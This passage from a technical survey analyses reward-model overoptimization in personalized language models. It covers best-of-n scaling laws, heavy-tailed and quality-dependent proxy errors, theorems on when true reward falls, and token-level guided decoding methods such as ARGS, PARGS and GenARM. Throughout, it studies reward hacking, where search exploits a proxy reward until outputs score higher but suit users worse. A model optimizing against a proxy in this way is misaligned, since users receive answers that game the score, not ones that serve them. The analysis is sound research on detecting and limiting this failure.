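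Starting from 16 draws, asking the user for four times as many comparisons increases the gain by about half, while taking four times as many draws increases it by a third. The extra draws also require more computation on every future query, whereas the user only has to make the extra comparisons once.

### How a good reward model can produce a fall

With either independent noise or a wrong vector, true reward stays in a fixed proportion to the proxy, so more search either always raises true reward or always lowers it. For true reward to rise and then fall, its relation to the proxy must change at high scores.

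Suppose a user likes some feature $x$, such as informality, but only up to a point. The true reward is $x - 0.3x^2$, which peaks at $x = 1.67$ and declines beyond it. The reward model has learned that more is better, so the proxy is simply $x$. There is no noise at all, and $x$ has a standard normal distribution across the reference model's answers. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then the winner's average $x$ minus 0.3 times its average $x^2$:

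| Draws $n$ | Average proxy reward | Average $x^2$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.30 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.55 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.41 | **0.74** |
| 64 | 2.34 | 5.70 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 8.15 | 0.38 |

The true reward peaks at about 16 draws, when the typical winner is roughly as informal as the user likes. With more draws, the search picks increasingly informal answers, so the proxy reward keeps rising while the user likes the results less. Best-of-256 still beats a single draw, and the search would do worse than a single draw only after a few thousand draws.

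This reward model is excellent by the usual standards. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.92, and it ranks 99% of random pairs correctly. It misranks a pair only when the two values of $x$ add up to more than 3.33, which happens in about one pair in 110. The noisy reward model above ranks only 67% of pairs correctly, but it never makes the true reward fall. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model will cause overoptimization, although it indicates how much a modest search can gain.

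A user who compares fifteen random pairs has only a 13% chance of seeing even one where the proxy's preference is wrong. Even with such a pair, a model that is linear in $x$ cannot represent a point past which more $x$ stops helping. Adding $x^2$ as a feature would solve the problem, but it would add another weight to estimate from the same fifteen choices.

The best number of draws also differs between users. If the true reward were $x - x^2/6$, putting the user's ideal three standard deviations above average, true reward would keep rising until about 500 draws. A service that uses the same $n$ for everyone will search too much for some users and too little for others, even if its reward model makes the same kind of mistake about all of them.

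Gao and colleagues expect that errors of this kind, which they call extremal, cause most of the fall in their experiments. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length without limit, and the search then finds answers too long for that pattern to hold. They distinguish this from rewarding a feature that is merely correlated with quality. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may reward length itself, and selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. They expect this error to behave much like noise.

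### Errors with heavy tails

Noise can also remove the gain if it is occasionally enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), an error $Z$ has a heavy tail if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(Z > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

When an answer's proxy score is far above all the others and both true reward and error follow normal distributions, the most likely explanation is that both are high, because a moderately large value of each is more probable than a huge value of one. If the error is heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation is a huge error, so the score contains almost no information about quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true reward of answers scoring above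 a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, which is what picking at random would achieve. The proof requires a slightly stricter condition on the error than the definition above.

Gui and colleagues extend this to best-of-n sampling with a bounded true reward. As $n$ grows, the true reward approaches its maximum if the errors are normal. If they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off between the average and the maximum. If they are heavy-tailed, it returns to the average, which is what a single draw gives, so if any larger $n$ beats a single draw, the true reward must peak and then fall.

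They also simulated the process with up to 512 draws, using Student's t distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward fell in every simulation, whatever the correlation between proxy and true reward. With 30, it rose throughout. The theory predicts a fall there too, but too far beyond 512 draws to affect a realistic search.

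It is unclear whether real reward models make heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. The evidence from random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They infer light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores, which seems reasonable, but the models they tested were not personalized.

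Best-of-n is also less exposed to such errors than training is. A language model trained against a heavy-tailed reward can put a tiny probability on a few wildly overrated answers and achieve an enormous average reward with a KL divergence close to zero. Best-of-n can't do this, because it needs about a million draws to find an answer that the reference model gives once in a million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the average proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of $\ln n$, for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones but not the heaviest. This bound rules out the extreme failure possible in training, but a slowly growing proxy reward can still come mostly from error.

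### Larger errors on worse answers

The scores Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, so they suggest that errors that depend on an answer's quality caused the falls in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Such errors can undo the gains from search even if they are normally distributed with mean zero at every level of quality. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large errors on mediocre ones. Extreme scores would then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, and with enough search the true reward would fall back to the average.

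If the reward model's errors are largest on bad answers, best-of-n can do worse than no search. Gui and colleagues prove that when the errors are normal but their spread depends on quality, the true reward of best-of-n approaches the quality level with the greatest spread as n grows. In one of their simulations where the true reward fell, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out a simple case in which every answer is right or wrong. Right answers have normal scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers have a lower mean $\mu_w$ but a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$. With few draws the higher mean matters more, and best-of-n helps. With many draws the larger spread matters more, and the top score increasingly belongs to a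 wrong answer. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest right one at roughly $n^\star$ draws, where

$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Suppose the means differ by 1 and right answers have a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about seven draws if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, and at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. So a small difference in spread determines whether best-of-64 is safe, and fifteen comparisons from a user would give almost no information about that difference. In a personalized system, "right" would mean suited to the user. Scores for unsuitable answers could be more variable, since a user's comparisons may include few answers of the kinds they dislike, but none of these papers measured this.

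### When must true reward fall?

Khalaf and colleagues tried to describe all these possibilities with one theorem. Let $\theta$ be the strength of a search, such as $n$, and let $f(\theta)$ be the expected true reward of its output. Their definition of reward hacking requires a value $\theta^\dagger$ such that $f(\theta) < f(\theta^\dagger)$ for every $\theta > \theta^\dagger$, and the largest such value is the hacking threshold.

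Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions, with $p_\theta(x)$ as the probability density of outputs with proxy score $x$:

- For any two search strengths $\theta_2 > \theta_1$, the ratio $p_{\theta_2}(x)/p_{\theta_1}(x)$ strictly increases with $x$, so a stronger search always shifts weight towards higher scores.
- The derivative of $\ln p_\theta(x)$ with respect to $\theta$ is continuous and strictly increasing in $x$.
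- The true reward is a bounded, non-negative function of $x$.

Best-of-n satisfies the first two conditions if $x$ is the proxy rank. By the theorem, $f$ then follows one of four regimes: it only rises, only falls, rises then falls, or falls then rises. The examples in the table fit these regimes if the true reward has limits at extreme values.

| Regime | With a little search | With a lot of search | Example |
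|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Independent normal noise |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | A feature the user likes up to a point: $x - 0.3x^2$ |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | A feature the user dislikes in moderation but enjoys in extremes: $0.3x^2 - x$ |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | A user vector with a negative cosine |

Under the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem, the true reward changes direction at most once. Despite the theorem's title, the true reward doesn't have to fall, because monotonic improvement is one of the outcomes the theorem allows.

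Which regime applies depends on both ordinary and extreme answers. A second draw helps if the higher-scoring of two random answers is better on average than the other, and heavy search helps if true reward still rises with the proxy score at the top. Khalaf and colleagues instead identify the regime from the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest proxy scores. But the slope at the lowest scores doesn't determine whether a second draw helps, because best-of-two depends on the whole pool of answers.

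Even the claim of a single turning point is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for everything else. This satisfies all three assumptions. The average true reward of best-of-n is $0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$, which rises from 0.40 with one draw to 0.61 with three, falls to 0.06 with 64 and rises again to 0.63 with 1,000. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with $\theta$.

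Gui and colleagues prove that the true reward of best-of-n, as a function of $n$, never has more turning points than $Q(u)$, the average true reward at each proxy rank. If $Q$ has a single peak, so does the true reward of best-of-n, and a developer can stop increasing $n$ at the first decline because no larger $n$ will do better. If $Q$ has several peaks, the first decline may come before the best $n$. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing $n$, relies on there being at most one peak.

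A rise over the tested range does not guarantee a rise beyond it either. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top fraction $\delta$ of proxy scores can affect at most a fraction $1 - (1-\delta)^n$ of the answers that best-of-n returns. For a fault in the top 0.1%, the limit is 1.6% of answers with 16 draws, 6% with 64 and 23% with 256. A developer who tested only up to 16 draws would probably miss it.

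## How the damage scales with candidates, model size and preference data

Researchers have run best-of-n with tens of thousands of draws to find where the true reward peaks. In each of these experiments, a gold reward model supplied the preferences instead of people, so the curves show how well a small model imitates a larger one. Gao and colleagues, who ran the earliest of these studies, note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and they think this mismatch could be the larger part of the problem.

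### The best-of-n curve

Gao and colleagues used a reference model with 1.2 billion parameters and trained each proxy on 90,000 comparisons. The gold model always preferred the answer that it scored higher, so the labels contained no noise. They shifted the gold scores so that a single draw averaged zero, and measured distance from the reference model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$. The average gold score of best-of-n then followed a simple curve:

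$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial slope, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gain shrinks. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws. They then ran the search with up to 60,000 draws, and the formula predicted the results well. The test was less demanding than it sounds, because sixty times as many draws increase $d$ by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

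The gold score peaks where the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ reaches zero, which gives the distance, the divergence and the height of the peak:

$$d^\star = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}^\star = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R(d^\star) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The informality example, with a true reward of $x - 0.3x^2$, produces a curve of roughly this shape. The winner's average informality grows roughly in proportion to $d$, so the part the user likes grows with $d$ and the part they dislike with $d^2$.

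Suppose that the peak comes at 64 draws. The formula then fixes the rest of the curve:

| Distance, as a multiple of $d^\star$ | KL divergence (nats) | Draws | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 5 | 75% |
| 1 | 3.17 | 64 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 7.14 | 3,400 | 75% |
| 2 | 12.70 | 890,000 | 0% |

Five draws give three quarters of the best possible gain, so a developer who isn't sure where the peak is loses little by stopping early. A developer who stops late can lose much more if the reward model is worse than they think. If $\beta$ is twice as large, the peak moves from 64 draws to five, its height halves, and best-of-64 gives no gain.

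### Larger models and more data

Both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, roughly with the logarithm of their size. Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and had a smaller $\beta$. Gao and colleagues interpret the smaller $\beta$ as greater robustness to answers unlike those in the training data.

Enlarging the reference model from 1.2 billion to six billion parameters raised the starting gold score and reduced the gain from the search. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both sizes, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This comparison covers only two sizes, so the evidence is limited, but it gives no sign that a more capable reference model exploits a given proxy faster.

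Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, and needed far more divergence to reach its peak. (A penalty on divergence didn't improve the gold score available at any given distance.)

Gao and colleagues fixed the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the researchers found no simple formula relating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the amount of data.

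Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. To test whether too few training steps were the cause, Gao and colleagues ran four passes over 2,000 comparisons. The loss on held-out pairs fell only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), and the gold score after the search didn't change. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes the same number of steps, brought the loss down to 0.655, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more passes over the old ones. Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxies need about as much data as smaller ones, but they add that some of their unpublished results contradict this finding and that it may be peculiar to the set-up.

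### A ceiling on the gain from M comparisons

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplies the missing formula for preference data. It starts from a simplified selection problem with a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. An annotator compares $M$ pairs of answers, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or future prompts. The system then receives a prompt and picks a suitable answer. It may use the comparisons, but its choices must stay within an average of $K$ nats of a reference model that ignores reward.

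Let $\Delta$ be the system's average gain in true reward over the reference model. Aouad and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of $\ln M$ and $K$. Increasing either the search budget or the number of comparisons soon stops helping if the other is small.

The proof has two halves. One uses only the divergence budget. Write $R_J$ for the true reward of the chosen answer. The reference model chooses without regard to reward, so under it $R_J$ follows the normal distribution, and for any $t > 0$

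$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{t(R_J-\mu)}\big] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

A standard inequality limits how far the average of any quantity $f$ can move when the distribution moves away from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] \le D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

Setting $f = t(R_J - \mu)$ and dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Excellent answers are so rare under a normal distribution that each further step up in reward requires more divergence than the last.

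The other half ignores the budget and limits what $M$ comparisons could possibly reveal. The pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers. The system knows nothing about any answer outside them, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Of the compared answers, at most $2pM$ suit the new prompt on average, and even a system that knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best one. Let $Z$ be the amount by which that best answer exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. The exponential of a maximum can't exceed the sum of the exponentials, so

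$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The right-hand side is at most $1+2pM$ times $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. By Jensen's inequality, $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]$ is at most the logarithm of the left-hand side, and therefore

$$\Delta \le \mathbb{E}[Z] \le \frac{\ln(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

With the best choice of $t$, this becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the ceiling. Neither limit requires accurate labels, so the ceiling also holds for noisy Bradley-Terry choices.

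Aouad and colleagues also construct a system that comes near the ceiling. An annotator compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers once, which produces a full ranking. For a new prompt, the system randomly draws at most $e^K$ of the ranked answers that suit the prompt and returns the highest-ranked. If $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4, the gain is at least a fixed fraction of $\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K, \ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. For large budgets, the ceiling is at most about $\sqrt{2}$ times what this system achieves. With noisy labels, the system ranks answers by their share of wins, and the loss from ranking errors disappears as $M$ grows.

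The theorem limits the gain but doesn't predict a fall. The proxy in the proof is the best estimate that the comparisons allow. For the answers selected with it, the average proxy reward equals the average true reward, so there is no winner's curse. This isn't guaranteed for trained reward models, and whether their peaks follow the same law needs to be tested experimentally.

### Testing the law

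Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, sampled 600 answers to each from a four-billion-parameter language model, and paired the answers into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then used each proxy to search up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any number of sampled answers.

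For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten values of $M$, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$. Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and search method, the fit to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The search methods were best-of-n and a reweighting of the 8,192 answers that approximates the exact optimum for a given divergence penalty.

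In the noisy condition, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The peaks still followed the law, though less closely. This kind of noise mostly flips labels on pairs with similar gold scores, where a wrong label does little harm.

The experiments give much stronger evidence against fast growth with $M$ than for growth as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0% of the variation with noiseless labels and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ with noisy ones. No statistical test for this proxy distinguished the two fits, as expected, since $\sqrt{\ln M}$ is almost a straight line in $\ln M$ over the tested range. At the midpoint they differ by only 4% of the total rise. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests did favour $\sqrt{\ln M}$.

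The ten proxies in each fit also appear to be successive snapshots from one pass through the data, which would give a smoother curve than ten separate training runs. Each training step used 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the smallest proxy had taken one step and the largest 500, so the number of comparisons, the variety of prompts and the amount of training grew together. Gao and colleagues' results from repeated passes suggest that the data matters more than the number of steps, but neither study separates the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.

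The law held even where its assumption of normally distributed gold scores failed. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four of the test prompts, and none followed a normal distribution exactly. All four distributions were skewed towards low scores, most strongly for a creative-writing prompt.

### Small reward models with noisy labels

The curves are less orderly for the small reward models that Khalaf and colleagues trained. Their reference model had 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was trained on human preferences. They trained proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either accurate labels or 25% label noise, and repeated each combination with four random seeds. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

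In some runs the gold score rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In others it fell from the first extra draw, so the best setting was no search. In a few, it stayed flat or declined over a long range and then rose when the number of draws was very high. The rise and fall was more pronounced with noisy labels and easier to see with less data, but it also occurred with accurate labels.

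Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a proxy trained on little data can give a deceptive gain at first, while the errors of a proxy trained on more data may show up immediately. This is hard to reconcile with the other two studies, in which more data raised the gold score. Each combination was run only four times, so some of the pattern could be due to chance.

Runs that failed from the start are easy to catch. If answers get worse when the proxy chooses between just two candidates, it is misranking ordinary pairs, and a modest set of labelled pairs would reveal this. The same test would miss a proxy that helps with few candidates but hurts with many.

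Even when a reward model never makes accuracy fall as draws increase, reaching high accuracy can take a great many draws. Suppose that 10% of answers are right, and that the reward model's scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, but the mean for right answers is one standard deviation higher. A perfect judge would find a right answer among 64 draws 99.9% of the time. Best-of-64 with this reward model returns a right answer just under half the time, and best-of-1,024 about 70% of the time. Yano and colleagues show that, for normally distributed scores, the failure rate shrinks exponentially with the number of draws under a perfect judge, but much more slowly under an imperfect reward model.

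### One user with fifteen comparisons

Aouad and colleagues' formula gives a rough sense of how much search a single user's data might support. They recommend a budget $K$ that grows with $\ln(pM)$. If every answer suits every prompt ($p = 1$) and the user's own $M$ comparisons are the only data, setting $K = \ln M$ corresponds to about 2.7 draws per comparison.

| Comparisons $M$ | Ceiling if $p = 1$ | Ceiling if $p = 0.01$ | Draws at which $K = \ln M$ |
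|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.6σ | 0.7σ | 40 |
| 600 | 3.8σ | 2.3σ | 1,600 |
| 300,000 | 5.2σ | 4.2σ | 820,000 |

With $p = 1$, having 20,000 times as many comparisons only doubles the ceiling. At fifteen comparisons, the budget corresponds to best-of-40.

That figure illustrates the law, but the constants are too loose for it to serve as a setting. Setting $K$ to the full upper limit, $\ln(1+2M)$, would give 83 draws, and setting it to $\ln\sqrt{2M}$, the quantity in the guaranteed gain, would give 14. The ceiling of 2.6σ is loose too, since fifteen comparisons are just enough to compare every pair among six answers, and the best of six gains 1.27σ on average.

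The value of $p$ matters even more, and nobody has measured it for a real user. Aouad and colleagues treat it as a stylized measure of how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. Their own results suggest it is well below 1. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of 8 nats, which equals $\ln M$ at about 3,000 comparisons. If the law held literally with $p = 1$, the search budget would have become the limit there and the peaks would have stopped rising, but they kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. With $p = 0.01$, the formula gives a budget of about a quarter of a nat, or roughly two draws, for a user with fifteen comparisons.

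Fifteen comparisons is also far below the tested range, which starts at 600, and the two formulas that fit the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy equally well disagree there. The fit to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ drops 86% as much from 600 comparisons to 15 as it rises from 600 to 300,000, while the fit to $\ln M$ drops 59% as much.

The model also has no features, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Personalized reward models, however, generalize from the answers a user has compared to those they haven't. If users differ only in whether they like long or short answers, one reliable choice shows which a user prefers, and best-of-256 then gains 2.83σ, although the formula gives a ceiling of 1.48σ for a single comparison. In the earlier calculation with a six-feature user vector, quadrupling the number of comparisons increased the gain by about half, but going from 15 to 60 comparisons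 raises the formula's ceiling by only 18%.

The formula also has a single $M$ for the amount of preference data, but a personalized reward model draws on two kinds. Thousands of choices by other people may determine its features, while fifteen choices by the user determine that user's weights. Setting $M$ to the total would justify a very long search even when the user's weights are badly wrong, but setting it to fifteen would ignore what the features already capture about good answers.

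## Guiding each token with a personalized reward

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward at every token, so it can produce an answer that the reference model, and therefore best-of-n, would almost never generate. It also generates one answer instead of 64. But the reward model has to score text that stops mid-sentence.

### One step of ARGS

At each step of ARGS, the method of Khanov and colleagues, the reference model lists its $k$ most likely next tokens (ten in the main experiments). The reward model then scores the answer so far with each candidate added in turn. ARGS multiplies each reward by the weight $w$, adds the candidate's log-probability and keeps the candidate with the highest total.

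Suppose a user who likes informal answers asks whether eggs are safe to eat a few days past their date. Three of the candidates for the first word are:

| Candidate | Probability | Log-probability | Reward | Score at $w = 0.5$ | Score at $w = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generally | 60% | −0.51 | 0.2 | **−0.41** | −0.21 |
| Yes | 30% | −1.20 | 0.8 | −0.80 | **0.00** |
| Yep | 2% | −3.91 | 2.4 | −2.71 | −0.31 |

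At the smaller weight, ARGS keeps the word the reference model favoured, but at the larger one it switches to "Yes". At weights above about 1.7, it would pick "Yep", which the reference model writes one time in fifty. A random version of ARGS draws a candidate with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With only these candidates, that version would choose "Yep" 29% of the time at $w = 1.5$.

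Multiplying a user vector by ten doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, but in ARGS it has the same effect as multiplying $w$ by ten. For the user with six comparisons, weakening the penalty on large weights widened the gap between two answers' scores from 0.7 to 3.5 points, raising the model's confidence in one choice from 66% to 97%. ARGS would then steer five times as hard between two such answers, although the user's choices hadn't changed. A value of $w$ that works well for one reward model may therefore work badly for another. Khanov and colleagues chose 1.5 for one family of language models and 2 for another, while *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) used 0.5 or 1, depending on the benchmark.

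Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS raised the average reward, measured with the same reward model that guided the decoding, by about 20% over greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token. When they increased the reward's weight $w$ further, the average reward fell again and the answers drifted away from the prompt. They suspect that a high weight favours short-term rewards. Under best-of-n, the average proxy reward can't fall as $n$ grows, but in ARGS it can fall as $w$ grows, because each step maximizes the score of a fragment instead of the finished answer. Too large a weight can therefore cause a failure that isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, since even the proxy reward goes down.

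### Scoring unfinished answers

Short-term rewards would do no harm if a fragment's score reflected the finished answers it was likely to lead to. The exact solution of the usual objective (reward minus a penalty on KL divergence) implies what that score should be. With $w = 1/\beta$, the ideal score for the first $t$ tokens is

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \frac{1}{w} \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{w\,r(x,y)} \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]$$

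$V$ averages over every way the reference model might finish the answer, with extra weight on endings that score well. If ARGS used $V$ as its reward, considered every possible next token, and sampled a token instead of picking the highest-scoring one, it would reproduce the exact solution. But computing $V$ requires summing over all possible endings, so ARGS uses the reward model to score the partial answer as if it were finished.

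Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that nothing in the reward model's training supports this shortcut. Bradley-Terry training on finished answers constrains only the final scores. For example, a three-token answer with a final reward of 2 could score 0, 0 and 2 as it grows, or 5, −3 and 2. Reward models that give either set of scores would fit the training comparisons equally well, and both could rank finished answers perfectly. But with the first set, ARGS would write exactly what the reference model writes until the last token, while with the second it would push hard for a particular opening for no good reason.

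The theorem describes what training allows, but real networks may behave better. A model that has learned to recognize informal answers will probably recognize an informal opening too. ARGS also did better than its theory suggests, since GPT-4 judged its answers at least as good as those from greedy decoding in 64% of cases.

Rashid and colleagues used 40 pairs of human-written summaries to test how well a reward model trained on full texts judges fragments. They cut some pairs to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, left others whole, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. The model agreed with them on 80% of the uncut pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened pairs, respectively. This evidence is weak because there were only about ten pairs at each length, and people may also find fragments hard to judge.

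Some personal preferences are hard to detect in a partial answer. At each step, all the candidates make the answer one token longer, so a feature that measures length has the same value for all of them. A user's taste for short answers can influence the choice only when one of the candidates would end the answer, or when the reward model has learned which openings lead to long answers. Rezk and colleagues, who tested ARGS with users' own data, make the general point that a reward model can rank whole answers well and still guide the choice of tokens badly.

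### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' repair is to train the reward model on fragments as well. They cut both answers in a comparison to their first $i$ tokens, keep the original label, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^{+}_{\le i}) - r(x, y^{-}_{\le i})\big)$$

Many of these labels are uninformative, because a good answer and a bad one can open with the same words. But with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the errors average out, and the difference between two fragments' scores gives the probability that an answer beginning with one fragment beats an answer beginning with the other. That probability is based on how answers in the training data continue, and the guided model may continue differently.

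Rashid and colleagues also prove that the resulting method, PARGS, doesn't sample from the exact solution for finished answers. Its probability for each token is proportional to a ratio of two different solutions, one for fragments of length $i$ and one for fragments of length $i-1$. They accept this inexactness so that the method runs in reasonable time.

The repair helped most on Reddit summaries. When both methods selected tokens greedily, the average reward, as scored by a separate reward model, was 1.57 for ARGS and 2.06 for PARGS. It reached 2.36 when PARGS sampled its tokens. On dialogue, the improvement was smaller than the margin of error. Best-of-10 scored slightly lower than PARGS on summaries but much higher on dialogue (0.17 against −0.88) and on a set of general instructions (1.15 against 0.21).

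However, PARGS adds only 47% to the computation when the reward model is about a twentieth the size of a seven-billion-parameter language model, while best-of-10 adds 900%. This makes token guidance attractive for small personalized reward models. Training on prefixes doesn't reduce the need for personal data, though, because cutting fifteen comparisons into hundreds of fragments still leaves only fifteen choices by the user.

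### Rewards built for tokens

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, give the reward model the form of a language model, so that it scores every possible next token directly. The reward of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under this model, $\pi_r$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \ln \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers. Each token's reward is a log-probability, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one at every step. This rules out a reward model that gives zero until the last token, because a reward of zero would mean a probability of 100% for every candidate. Using log-probabilities doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express, because any reward function becomes a log-probability after a shift that depends only on the prompt, and such a shift doesn't affect comparisons.

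During decoding, GenARM gives each token the score

$$s(v) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \ln \pi_r(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and samples in proportion to $e^{s(v)}$. It needs one pass through each model per token, whereas ARGS has to score every candidate separately. On 300 prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's answer to ARGS's 65% of the time and ARGS's 26% of the time. GenARM still only approximates the exact solution, because it combines the two models token by token instead of over whole answers.

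GenARM stays near the reference model because a token is likely to be chosen only if both models give it a reasonable probability. The reward model starts out as an ordinary language model, so nonsense should score badly under both. But the reward model's training includes no penalty for moving away from fluent text, and a large $w$ would leave the reference model with little influence.

To personalize GenARM, a developer can train a reward model for each quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and add up the models' log-probabilities using the user's weights. These weights form a user vector that is applied at every token, but each quality needs its own model. *PARM* (2025) instead trains a single reward model that takes the weights into account.

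Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, also weight features by preference, but each feature is a log-ratio. It compares a trained model $\hat\pi_\theta$ with the same model before training, $\hat\pi_0$:

$$s(v) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, \lambda_u^\top \ln \frac{\hat\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\hat\pi_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

PAD predicts the user's weights $\lambda_u$ from a written description of their preferences, so it needs no comparisons from a new user. It gives a token zero reward if training left that token's probability unchanged. The reference model's log-probability and a limit of ten candidates help keep the text plausible, but they did not stop the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from falling once the weight $w$ passed a certain point. Chen and colleagues suggest that the text had moved too far from the base model's learned knowledge.

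CoPe uses no separate reward model. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, fine-tune an adapter on text that the user wrote, then compare the personalized model with the base model:

$$s(v) = \ln \pi_{\text{user}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score rewards words that are more typical of this user than of people in general. A high probability under the base model lowers a token's score, so the score doesn't pull the text towards that model. CoPe instead relies on a filter that drops any token whose probability under the personalized model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. Bu and colleagues argue that the adapter also keeps the two models close, because the original weights stay frozen. But an adapter's small size limits the kinds of change it can make more than how large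 those changes are, so the distance between the models also depends on how the adapter is trained.

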